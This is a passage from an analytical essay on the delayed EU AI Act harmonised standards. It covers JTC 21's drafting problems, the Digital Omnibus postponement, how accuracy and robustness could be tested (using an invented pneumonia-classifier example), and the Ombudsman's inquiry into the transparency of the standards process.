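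JTC 21 has also spread its experts rather thinly. In July 2026 it had 35 documents in development, many of them outside the Commission's request. One of the few standards it had already published, on the skills of a professional AI ethicist, was also outside the request. ETUC reported that in September 2025 the Technical Board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the request until the requested standards had been through enquiry. The board could reasonably have introduced this pause two years earlier.

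The standards also depend on one another. The risk management draft that went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 lists prEN 18229-1, under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight", as a document whose content forms part of its own requirements. When prEN 18229-1 went to enquiry three weeks later, its title was "Logging". Transparency and human oversight had moved to other documents, so the risk management draft now refers to material that is no longer in prEN 18229-1. The reference is easy to correct, but a company can't follow the risk management standard in full until the documents it relies on are finished. JTC 21 set up a forum to catch such problems, along with conflicting terms and gaps between the groups' texts.

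International standards have saved JTC 21 less work than they might have. ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026, but M/613 allows JTC 21 to base a harmonised standard on an international one only if the text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 failed that test. Two documents now cover logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. The first reached its final draft in spring 2026, just as the second went to enquiry (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). ETUC had expected the international text to support the Act's logging requirement "at least in part", but JTC 21 still had to write a European standard.

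The short timetable and the unfinished Act affected all ten subjects about equally, so they don't explain why the quality management standard is finished while accuracy has no draft. The subjects differ in the kind of standard they need. A quality management standard describes procedures, and industry has been writing standards like that for decades. The risk management draft is similar, because it requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but sets no levels itself. Standards on accuracy, robustness and datasets have to cover measurement, which has less settled practice to borrow from, and fewer people are qualified to write them. The Commission and JTC 21 are therefore probably both right about expertise and complexity, at least for the standards still missing.

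### Speeding up the drafting

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards adopted exceptional measures to publish the standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also agreed that a draft that passed its public enquiry vote could be published without the formal vote that normally follows.

ETUC reported that some experts in the working groups objected. Their objection is understandable, since a working group normally settles a text clause by clause, and for these six drafts it would instead receive a finished version "for information and final comments". The loss of the formal vote matters more, because national bodies often approve a draft at enquiry while attaching comments that they want dealt with before the final vote. Under the package, those comments are left for the next edition.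 If a consumer organisation found a gap in the human oversight draft during the enquiry and the vote was still positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the gap in it, and companies might follow that version for years.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defended the package as "exceptional and temporary". It said that every draft would still go to its working group and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders, and that JTC 21 would start on the next edition immediately after publication. JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

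This answer is reasonable for the drafting group, because a public enquiry can still stop a bad draft, but it is weaker for the vote. Without a final vote, the enquiry is the last chance to insist on a change, so a national body with serious comments has more reason to vote no. Some may have voted no for this reason on EN 18286, the first requested standard to go to enquiry after the package. That vote failed, so the shortcut did not apply and the standard went through a formal vote.

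CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes this shortcut of publishing directly after a positive enquiry the default route for European standards generally, as part of changes that CEN is phasing in from the last quarter of 2026. Unlike the AI version, the general one still requires a formal vote if a committee makes technical changes after the enquiry. Members who comment can therefore get a correction into the first edition, though this causes some delay.

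While CEN and CENELEC were removing a step, the Commission announced at the Copenhagen meeting that it would add one, assessing every requested draft before the public enquiry to see whether it was fit for citation. The cybersecurity draft shows how this can delay a standard. Working group 5 had shared it with the Commission by November 2025, and the Commission replied with a list of improvements needed for the text to support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team began a "comprehensive redrafting exercise", which it hoped to finish by Christmas, but the enquiry did not open until May. The Commission's check may also have led to the break-up of working group 4's two documents, which happened after the group had sent them for assessment or when it was about to.

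Even so, the early check is probably worth the time, because faults found after publication could leave a standard without a citation when companies have already paid for it.

By the end of October 2026, the package was far short of its target. Only one of the requested standards had been published, and that was without using the shortcut.

### How the delay changed the law

Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III were to apply from 2 August 2026, whether or not standards existed. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, that the high-risk rules apply only after it had confirmed that standards or other support tools were available. The rules would then apply six months after confirmation for Annex III uses and twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would still apply from 2 December 2027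 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Parliament and the Council dropped the link and turned the two backstops into fixed dates. The European Union adopted the final regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply. It postpones those rules by sixteen months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

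Legislators justified the fixed dates by citing legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays. A date tied to the standards would have made it harder for a company to decide when to hire compliance staff or book a notified body. It would also have created a bad incentive, because many of the people who write the standards work for companies that the rules will bind, and they would have had some influence over when those rules began. But with fixed dates, the rules will apply without the standards if the standards are late again. The Omnibus addresses this only in a recital, which says that the Commission should make sure support is in place "in due time".

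The main argument for postponement is the burden on providers of devising and defending their own methods. Legislators concluded that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected, and blamed both the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), but from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

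This argument is stronger for face recognition than for hiring tools, whose makers assess their own systems whether or not standards exist. Without them, face recognition companies would have needed a notified body in August 2026, and few such bodies may have been ready. The EU has also been willing to apply its rules for general-purpose models without standards.

The delay mainly harms the people whom the systems judge. For sixteen more months, a rejected job applicant can rely on equal treatment and data protection law, but not on the Act's requirements for data quality or human oversight. The effect will last much longer for some products, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy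 of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling new copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The delay also gives companies sixteen more months to bring such products to market.

Other critics think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", since they postponed the excessive requirements but left them in place. Raposo is right that later dates do not make the requirements easier to meet. But the missing standards are supposed to help with that, and until they exist it is difficult to judge how burdensome the requirements are.

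The Omnibus also gives JTC 21 and its sister committees more work. Article 40(2) of the Act now requires the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, for companies that must comply with both the Act and a sectoral product law. A maker of diagnostic software, for example, has to manage risks under both the Medical Devices Regulation and the Act. A joint standard could let it use one process, with one set of tests and one technical file. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but legislators want the joint documents to build on standards that the Commission has already cited under both laws. The only standard cited under the Act is EN 18286, so most of the joint work must wait for the overdue standards.

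Machinery makers will also be waiting for these standards. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the Machinery Regulation, which is to get equivalent requirements by August 2028. Until the Commission cites AI standards under that regulation, manufacturers may use those cited under the Act.

The postponement may be long enough for some subjects but not others. EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard must enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be available when the Annex III rules apply. The standards for risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity should be ready in time, provided none of them fails badly at enquiry. Judging by the German schedule, the transparency standard will be a few weeks late, though a positive vote and the new shortcut could make up the delay. Germany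 had listed no draft for accuracy and robustness, and standards on those subjects will probably arrive after the rules apply, even if the committee can reuse much of the text it finished in early 2026.

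## Turning accuracy and robustness into tests

Accuracy and robustness are the subjects furthest from a finished standard, and the law gives their drafters little to work with. *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, but it gives no figures. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13 also requires them to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. Under Article 15, the system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. No test can confirm that, because a provider could nearly always have added another safeguard.

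The legislators knew that methods for measuring accuracy and robustness were lacking. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with metrology authorities (the public institutes responsible for accurate measurement) to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The Act does not define accuracy or robustness. In the broad sense, accuracy is how often a system's output is right. Statisticians also use the word more narrowly, for the share of all answers that are correct. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. An international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, defines it as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no system could achieve. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness can be tested only once someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable,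 and against which changes.

Machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" to include resistance to attacks, such as slightly altering an image to fool a classifier. Article 15 treats such attacks under cybersecurity, which has its own draft standard. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists "adversarial resilience" under the former joint draft on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 will have to make sure these tests appear in one standard, rather than in slightly different versions in two.

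### One classifier at two hospitals

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses X-rays from Hospital A to develop software that detects pneumonia. It then tests the software on 1,000 new X-rays from Hospital A and 1,000 from Hospital B, which has older machines and fewer patients with pneumonia.

| Invented test results | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 50 |
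| Of these, correctly flagged | 92 | 35 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 900 | 950 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 45 | 38 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of pneumonia cases found) | 92% | 70% |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 95% | 96% |

The software is equally accurate at both hospitals by the narrow measure, but it misses 8% of pneumonia cases at Hospital A and 30% at Hospital B. Patients without pneumonia make up most of both test sets, so they largely determine the score. Software that cleared every patient would find no cases at Hospital B but would still score 95% there, slightly more than the real product.

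Whether sensitivity is the best measure depends on what the system is for. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let through only harmless videos, even if it blocks some acceptable ones. A shop may tolerate false alarms if the system catches most shoplifters.

If the company had tested its software only at Hospital A, it would not have noticed the problem. But the test at Hospital B is also rather small. The software found 35 of 50 cases there, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true sensitivity between about 56% and 81%. A buyer who required 80% could not be sure that the software had failed.

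Suppose the company tests robustness by adding slight noise to Hospital A's images and rotating them a few degrees, and the software still finds 90 of the 100 cases. The company could fairly call the software robust to noise and rotation, because these changes lowered sensitivity by only two percentage points, whereas the move to Hospital B lowered it by 22.

Real studies differ just as much in what they test. Tamponi and colleagues compared two that used the same type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. The first, on kidney cancer, tested the network against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The second, on tuberculosis, trained a network on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both were reasonable tests of robustness, but neither would have found the weakness the other tested for.

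The software in the example gives each X-ray a score and flags those above a cut-off. If the company lowers the cut-off at Hospital B, the software might find 44 of the 50 cases but wrongly flag 190 of the other patients. Sensitivity would rise to 88% and accuracy would fall to 80.4%. The lower cut-off might suit a clinic where a radiologist checks every flagged image, but the false alarms could overwhelm an emergency department with one doctor on duty at night.

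A general standard could therefore fix part of each choice and would have to leave the rest to someone who knows the use:

| Choice | What a general standard could fix | What depends on the use |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Reporting sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy when a condition is rare | Whether missed cases or false alarms do more harm |
| Test data | No patients from the training data, at least one outside site, a minimum number of cases | Which hospitals, machines and groups of patients to include |
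| Perturbation (the change applied) | How to produce each change and measure its effect | Which changes are likely to occur |
| Threshold | Setting the limit before the test and reporting the uncertainty | The limit itself |

### What the drafts are likely to settle

The dataset draft, prEN 18284, is the most likely to prevent a problem like the one at Hospital B. According to the abstract published by StandICT.eu, it covers test data as well as training data and defines metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides from June 2025 by Davenport, the head of the working group on data, lists "semantic independence of testing data" among the draft's subjects. This probably means that test examples should not be near-copies of training examples. For example, an X-ray taken a day after one of the same patient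 in the training data is a different file, but it is an easy test for the software. The slides also mark the section of the companion draft on measures of bias "help welcomed".

The planned accuracy standard is now part 4 of the AI trustworthiness framework. According to StandICT.eu, it will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". It could specify how to choose and report metrics, but is unlikely to set a required sensitivity for detecting pneumonia, for example. The *Robustness guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, refers readers to EN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, but JTC 21 has since given that number to transparency.

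More detailed methods will come from supporting standards. Nannini and colleagues list one for classification and similar tasks, one for computer vision and one for language. For robustness, the closest existing material is the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks. It distinguishes statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops on altered data, from formal methods, which prove mathematically that certain changes can't affect the output. A draft third part develops the statistical methods. Formal proofs are stronger but often narrow. As AESIA explains, a proof that a classifier still recognises a particular car after a five-degree rotation applies only to that image. Even many such proofs for Hospital A's X-rays would not prove anything about Hospital B's.

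Under the risk management draft, prEN 18228, the provider sets the limit. The draft's public sample, from iTeh Standards, states that providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company in the example would therefore decide how many missed cases of pneumonia are acceptable, taking account of the state of the art. It would also have to write a test plan and keep it in its risk management file. The practice of leaving risk levels to the provider comes from ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, which has a nearly identical sentence. The Commission has cited the European version of ISO 14971 under the Medical Devices Regulation, so it evidently doesn't consider the lack of fixed risk levels an obstacle to citation.

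Logging, the subject of prEN 18229-1, helps track accuracy after the sale. If Hospital A replaces its X-ray machines, the software's sensitivity may fall unnoticed. Bisconti and Galisai propose that logs include the inputs, outputs, confidence and model version, which would let an investigator connect a run of errors with the new machines. The logs would not record which patients had pneumonia, so the hospital would also have to compare the logged outputs with later diagnoses.

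Consistent performance is even harder to achieve with AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Until the standards are available, providers have to design their own tests, and AESIA's non-binding guide shows how. One of its examples is software that identifies false reports. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each and checks whether the classification stays the same. This test is easy to repeat, but random word changes do not reproduce how a frightened person or someone with limited Spanish might write. Wrongly dismissing such a report is the error the guide treats as especially serious. In the guide's other example, a system that supports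 decisions on promotion, the provider's design team sets the thresholds.

### The Commission's checklist

Before citing a standard, the Commission compares it with a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The European Commission described the main criteria in its reply to the Ombudsman:

- The requirements are coherent with EU law, and the standard does not interpret the legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
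- The wording is clear and leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and suitable for showing compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources.

EN 71-1, the toy standard, meets all of these with its pull test and its plastic cylinder. It will be harder to write an accuracy standard that satisfies the rule against arbitrary choices. If the standard lets each company set its own minimum sensitivity, one company may choose 75% and its competitor 95%. If it requires every AI system to reach 90%, it will be clear but useless, because a figure that suits detecting pneumonia has no bearing on grading exams.

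The Commission probably reads this criterion less strictly than its wording suggests. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission accepted in its original standardisation request that a standard cannot cover every intended purpose, and called for at least a range of technical options for providers to assess. The Commission has also cited EN 18286, which leaves the numerical limits in test plans to the provider. A provider's choice need not be arbitrary if the standard prescribes how to make it and what evidence to keep. But both pneumonia products could then benefit from the presumption, and a hospital would have to compare their instructions for use to find out that one misses five times as many cases.

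The Commission tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025, with about a dozen officials. The main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

Reproducibility is difficult because the same AI model can produce different outputs from the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define it as the stability of measured properties. A laboratory would first fix the software version and random settings, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change. If the company finds 35 cases of pneumonia at Hospital B and a second laboratory finds 34, the standard should specify whether the two results count as the same.

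The second laboratory also needs the X-rays. A toy test requires only a bear and a pulling device, but medical images are personal data, and a hospital may have good reasons not to share them. Publishing a standard set of images would give every laboratory access, but developers could then train their software on the test images. An independent body could instead keep the images private and test each product on request. The metrology authorities mentioned in Article 15(2) would be natural candidates, although they would need funding to keep collecting new images.

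The last criterion fits EN 18286 badly, since a quality management standard mostly regulates the company. The Commission was still sensible to cite it, because no standard could support Article 17 by describing only the product. The risk management draft may need similar leniency, as it has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence. The Commission has no such reason for leniency on accuracy and robustness, because Article 15 concerns the system itself.

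### General standards or standards for each use

The Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of horizontal standards, which apply to all kinds of AI system, with sector-specific provisions added only when strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide providers on particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for standards to be both this general and this prescriptive, at least for robustness. They point out that the Commission, in its request, allows specifications for particular domains and uses and encourages them where relevant.

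The case for a few general standards is largely practical. Annex III of the Act covers eight areas, each with several uses, and regulated products add many more. JTC 21 has struggled to find enough experts for one accuracy standard, so it won't be able to write a separate standard for each use for years. With separate standards, a company that sells the same underlying technology to banks and employers would also have to follow several documents with overlapping tests, and some new uses would have no standard at all.

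But general standards may lead to what Tamponi and colleagues call "superficial compliance". The company in the pneumonia example could document its metric, add noise to the images, meet its own limit and still sell software that fails at another hospital. A specialist standard for chest X-rays could require images from several hospitals and several makes of machine.

Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards, as do Bisconti and Galisai. A general standard would define the test methods, and sectoral documents would choose among them and add thresholds. A document for clinical software might set a minimum sensitivity and require the software's confidence estimates to be reliable for different groups of patients, while one for rail would use the same families of tests with different limits. Laboratories could then use the same tools for both.

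This seems the best arrangement, but JTC 21 has hardly begun on the second layer. The major projects listed by Portail Qualité in July 2026 include documents on computer vision but none on hiring, credit or education. The closest project to a sectoral profile is planned guidance on risk management for critical digital infrastructure. Medical software is better placed, because the joint standards required by the Digital Omnibus should cover it. No comparable product law covers hiring tools, so their thresholds would have to come from JTC 21 or from the provider.

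Tamponi and colleagues also want the standards bodies to maintain an online repository of good practice, to which providers could propose new tests as the technology changes. This would help engineers because a benchmark can become obsolete within months. The repository would not replace the standards, because only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission could not properly review a repository that changed every month, and delaying updates until the Commission had reviewed them would soon leave the repository out of date.

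### Can a fundamental right have a threshold?

The risk management draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. According to a Joint Research Centre analysis that Nannini and colleagues cite, this is unique among standards for EU product law and presents new challenges for conformity assessment bodies. Those that test lifts, for example, have no experience of judging discrimination.

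One objection to thresholds is that they treat a right as something a company may violate at a low enough rate. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so in principle a severe interference could become acceptable if it is rare. Engineers accept this reasoning for a machine part that fails once in a million uses, but a person who suffers discrimination has a claim however few others suffered it. The draft reflects this elsewhere by copying the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes even a single infringement of legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

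Courts also decide many rights cases by weighing the aim of a measure against its effects. EU equal treatment law prohibits an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The law sets no fixed percentage for that disadvantage, and a gap in error rates that is justified in one setting may be unlawful in another.

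Choosing what to measure is a judgement about fairness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pneumonia software finds 92% of cases and clears 95% of patients without the disease, among both the old and the young. If 10% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones have pneumonia, 67% of the alarms for older patients will be correct, but only 49% of those for younger patients. As long as the disease is more common in one group, software that makes mistakes generally can't equalise both these detection and clearance rates and the share of alarms that are correct. A standard that required equal detection and clearance rates would settle which kind of equality applies for every provider.

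The argument for thresholds is that people cannot detect much algorithmic discrimination without measuring it. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, but a test on thousands of applications may show that the software rejects older people far more often. A standard could require the provider to investigate and justify any gap in rejection rates above a set size. Such a threshold is easier to defend than one that declares every smaller gap acceptable, because it starts an inquiry without deciding whether the gap is lawful.

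The draft leaves the levels to providers here as well. Its annex on fundamental rights has sections on how their protection varies and on setting criteria for acceptable interference, but the annex is informative, so providers need not follow it. JTC 21 also plans a separate technical report on assessing the impact on fundamental rights. To ensure adequate protection, the European Commission relies on its own review and on the power of member states and the Parliament to object to a standard.

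Leaving thresholds out of the standard avoids having a committee of engineers quantify a right, but it lets the provider set the limit first. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, a company that follows the process but sets a lax limit could still claim a presumption of conformity with the Act's risk management requirements. An authority would then have to show why the limit was wrong. Equal treatment law would still apply in full, but enforcing it would often depend on a rejected applicant suspecting discrimination and going to court.

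## The Ombudsman's inquiry into who writes the standards

A company that follows a lax standard can still claim the presumption of conformity, so it matters who writes the standards and who checks them. On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, raised this with the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman has no power to investigate CEN and CENELEC because they are private bodies, so the complaint (case 1974/2025/MIK) was against the Commission for not making the two bodies more open.

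### The complaint

The group had been questioning the Commission since December 2024, when it was finishing a report on AI standards. In a letter of 8 January 2025, the European Commission (2025) replied that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produced, or for how they produced it. In May the group requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of working group 2, which drafts the standards on quality and risk management. The Commission answered in late August, after the group had complained. It said it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing who the experts worked for.

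According to the complaint, a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards, and the public cannot see which employer or client an expert represents. The group wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It based these requests on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies.

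Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with thirteen questions and a list of documents to inspect. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called the Commission's denial of responsibility "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". She also noted that the AI standards involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. One discretionary choice would be how large a gap in rejection rates should oblige a provider to investigate.

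### James Elliott and the duty to monitor

The case law Anjinho had in mind began with *James Elliott*, a 2016 case about crushed rock. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for the rock. The Court first had to decide whether it had the power to do so, because it can interpret acts of EU institutions, but CEN, which wrote the standard, is a private association.

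The Court held that the standard was part of EU law because CEN had written it to implement a directive, at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and because it gained legal effects only when the Commission published its reference. In its reasoning, the Court referred to "detailed monitoring" of CEN's work and to the Commission's confirmation that final drafts complied before publication.

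Anjinho treated the Commission's supervision as a duty. The Court was arguably describing supervision that already existed and using it to justify its jurisdiction. But the difference is small in practice, because if the Commission stopped supervising, it would undermine the Court's reason for treating a private text as law.

The European Commission did not contest the duty in its reply of 12 February 2026. It said the quotation from its earlier letter was incomplete because the letter had also mentioned its power to review standards and decide whether to endorse them. It now claimed a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but maintained that it could not interfere in the technical content as long as a standard followed the required procedure and matched the law.

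The Commission also listed improvements it had made since the judgment, including a new template for standardisation requests and guidance for the officials who check standards. The list includes the Vademecum, the Commission's handbook on standardisation, but this is wrong, or at least misleading, because the cited edition dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

### The Commission's officials in JTC 21

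Five of the seven Commission officials who observe JTC 21 come from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. The other two, who specialise in cybersecurity and in coordinating digital standards, are less active. The officials also take part in JTC 21's forum for finding contradictions between drafts and try to spot problems that would later prevent citation.

This is closer supervision than the letter of January 2025 suggested. Through it, the Commission has ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 and sent back the cybersecurity draft for improvement. But the AI Office will also review the finished standards, so officials who have advised a working group for years may have to judge a text they helped to shape. Although they will know the draft well, they may be slower to notice a fault they have already let pass.

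In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC, the consumer organisation ANEC called for a permanent assessment body within the Commission to cover all sectors. Its experts, drawn from several disciplines, would replace the outside consultants used for most standards. Such a body could review AI standards more independently than the unit that attends the meetings, provided its own staff did not attend them.

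### Counting the experts

Anjinho asked how many members of JTC 21 represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but pointed to a questionnaire on the experts' nationality, their gender and the interests they represented, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

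If the answers are representative, company employees are a minority in JTC 21, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint. But the Commission did not say in its reply how many experts answered, and the full results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login. The "independents" category is a particular problem because it could include consultants who work for technology companies. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, suppose 45 are company employees and 10 of the others are consultants with corporate clients. The survey would show industry in the minority, even though companies were paying 55 of the experts.

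A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because it counts an expert who drafts clauses every week the same as one who only reads the emails. A large company can easily send an engineer to a five-day meeting, like the one on EN 18286 in London in March 2026, but a small charity may struggle to pay for the trip.

The experts do not have the final say, because national standards bodies appoint them, hold the votes and decide the national positions, as ECOS's *Annex III proposals for CEN CENELEC governance review* (2022) explains. ECOS, which represents environmental groups in standardisation, found that participation fees, meeting locations and language kept some interests out of the national committees. A company with offices in several countries can try to influence several national positions, and a survey of JTC 21's experts would not detect this.

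Some of the evidence points the other way. Civil society and small firms hold several important posts in JTC 21:

- SBS, which represents small businesses, chairs working group 2.
- ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the task group on inclusiveness, with ANEC as co-chair.
- ANEC has experts in all the working groups.

ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. 5Rights (a children's rights group), Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit (which examines algorithms for bias) also take part. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year, SBS €1.65 million, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, but this money has to cover standards for every kind of product, from toys to lifts.

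The Commission argued that industry's central role is reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. That is fair, especially given the shortage of people who can write tests for accuracy and robustness, but it would not justify dominance by a few large companies. Neither the survey nor the Commission's reply establishes whether such dominance exists, and outsiders cannot check without knowing the participants' affiliations.

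### Closed minutes and undisclosed employers

Under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in their work. Under their code of conduct, experts and observers who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes should also not reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without their consent. An official who hears a company's engineer argue for a weaker clause therefore cannot freely say so in public.

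The Commission told Anjinho that it held no documents on JTC 21's membership or ongoing work when the group asked for them in May 2025. This is puzzling, since a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards that February. Perhaps the documents stay on CEN-CENELEC's platform, to which five officials in the AI Office unit have access, and the Commission does not regard reading them there as holding them. The group could not have answered its main question from the platform anyway, because it shows only which national body appointed each expert.

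In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law because of their legal effects. A draft has no such effects before it is cited, so the Commission concluded that the judgment does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. The Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to documents from the drafting process, as Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). Anyone should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission now that it has been cited, but access to the minutes of the meetings where it was drafted is still undecided.

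The Commission also argued that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards, and it had earlier cited personal data protection as a reason to withhold the documents. The commercial argument is plausible for a nearly finished draft, which some companies might use instead of buying the standard, but weak for a list of the experts' employers, which can't replace a standard. Publishing the employers without the experts' names would also avoid most of the privacy problem.

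The Commission rejected applying its rules for expert groups to JTC 21, mainly because members would have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude the AI providers whose expertise the committee needs. That is a reasonable objection to requiring the declaration, but publishing members' affiliations would not exclude anyone. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission's expert groups can include representatives of private interests, so openness about members is evidently compatible with industry taking part.

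CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The newsletter is useful, and ETUC has been frank about failed votes and disputes. But the newsletter is one participant's summary, and readers cannot check it against the minutes.

### The decision of November 2026

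By April 2026 Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and how it tried to include different interests. Transparency remained unresolved, so she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies and how it would handle requests for documents.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her conclusions, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), were that:

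- the Commission had taken "concrete steps" to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process;
- the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them;
- the Commission is working to increase civil society's participation.

Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to persuade the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so. The European Ombudsman's press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), highlighted this request in its title, although the Ombudsman had found in the Commission's favour on the complaint itself. The Commission may decline to follow the suggestions because the Ombudsman cannot give binding orders.

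The Commission could act on them when it extends or replaces the current standardisation request, by adding a duty to publish affiliations. The request expires in February 2027, before several of the standards will be ready. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the new terms, but doing so would put at risk the legal value of standards they have spent five years writing.

A change in the law would be more durable. According to Adach, the proposed standardisation regulation has new requirements on transparency and inclusivity. The Commission presented it as a way to help smaller firms take part, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). More small firms might reduce the influence of large ones, but outsiders would still need to know the participants' affiliations to tell whether it had.

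### How far to trust the presumption

Anjinho's finding about the Commission's review is encouraging, but the Commission had cited only one AI standard when she made it. EN 18286 was also relatively easy to review, because officials could compare it with the thirteen elements listed in Article 17. The Act gives no figures for accuracy, so officials will have much less to compare a draft accuracy standard with. They will depend more on the experts' judgement, so it will matter more who those experts work for.

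The Commission can also miss the significance of a single word, such as the "should" that made consultation on fundamental rights optional in the draft of EN 18286. There may have been good reasons for choosing "should", but a rejected job applicant cannot find out who argued for it or whether that person's employer sells recruitment software.

The applicant also has few ways to challenge the standard after citation, because only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. Under *James Elliott*, a national court hearing the applicant's case could ask the Court of Justice what the standard means, but this route is slower. Meanwhile, the company can keep relying on the presumption, and a market surveillance authority that doubts the standard has to make its case without knowing what the drafters considered and rejected.

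## The Commission's power to write common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies deliver late or produce a weak text. Common specifications give providers the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Act defines them as technical specifications "providing means to comply with certain requirements" (quoted from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*). The Commission has not used the power for AI, and in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to.

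### The steps in Article 41

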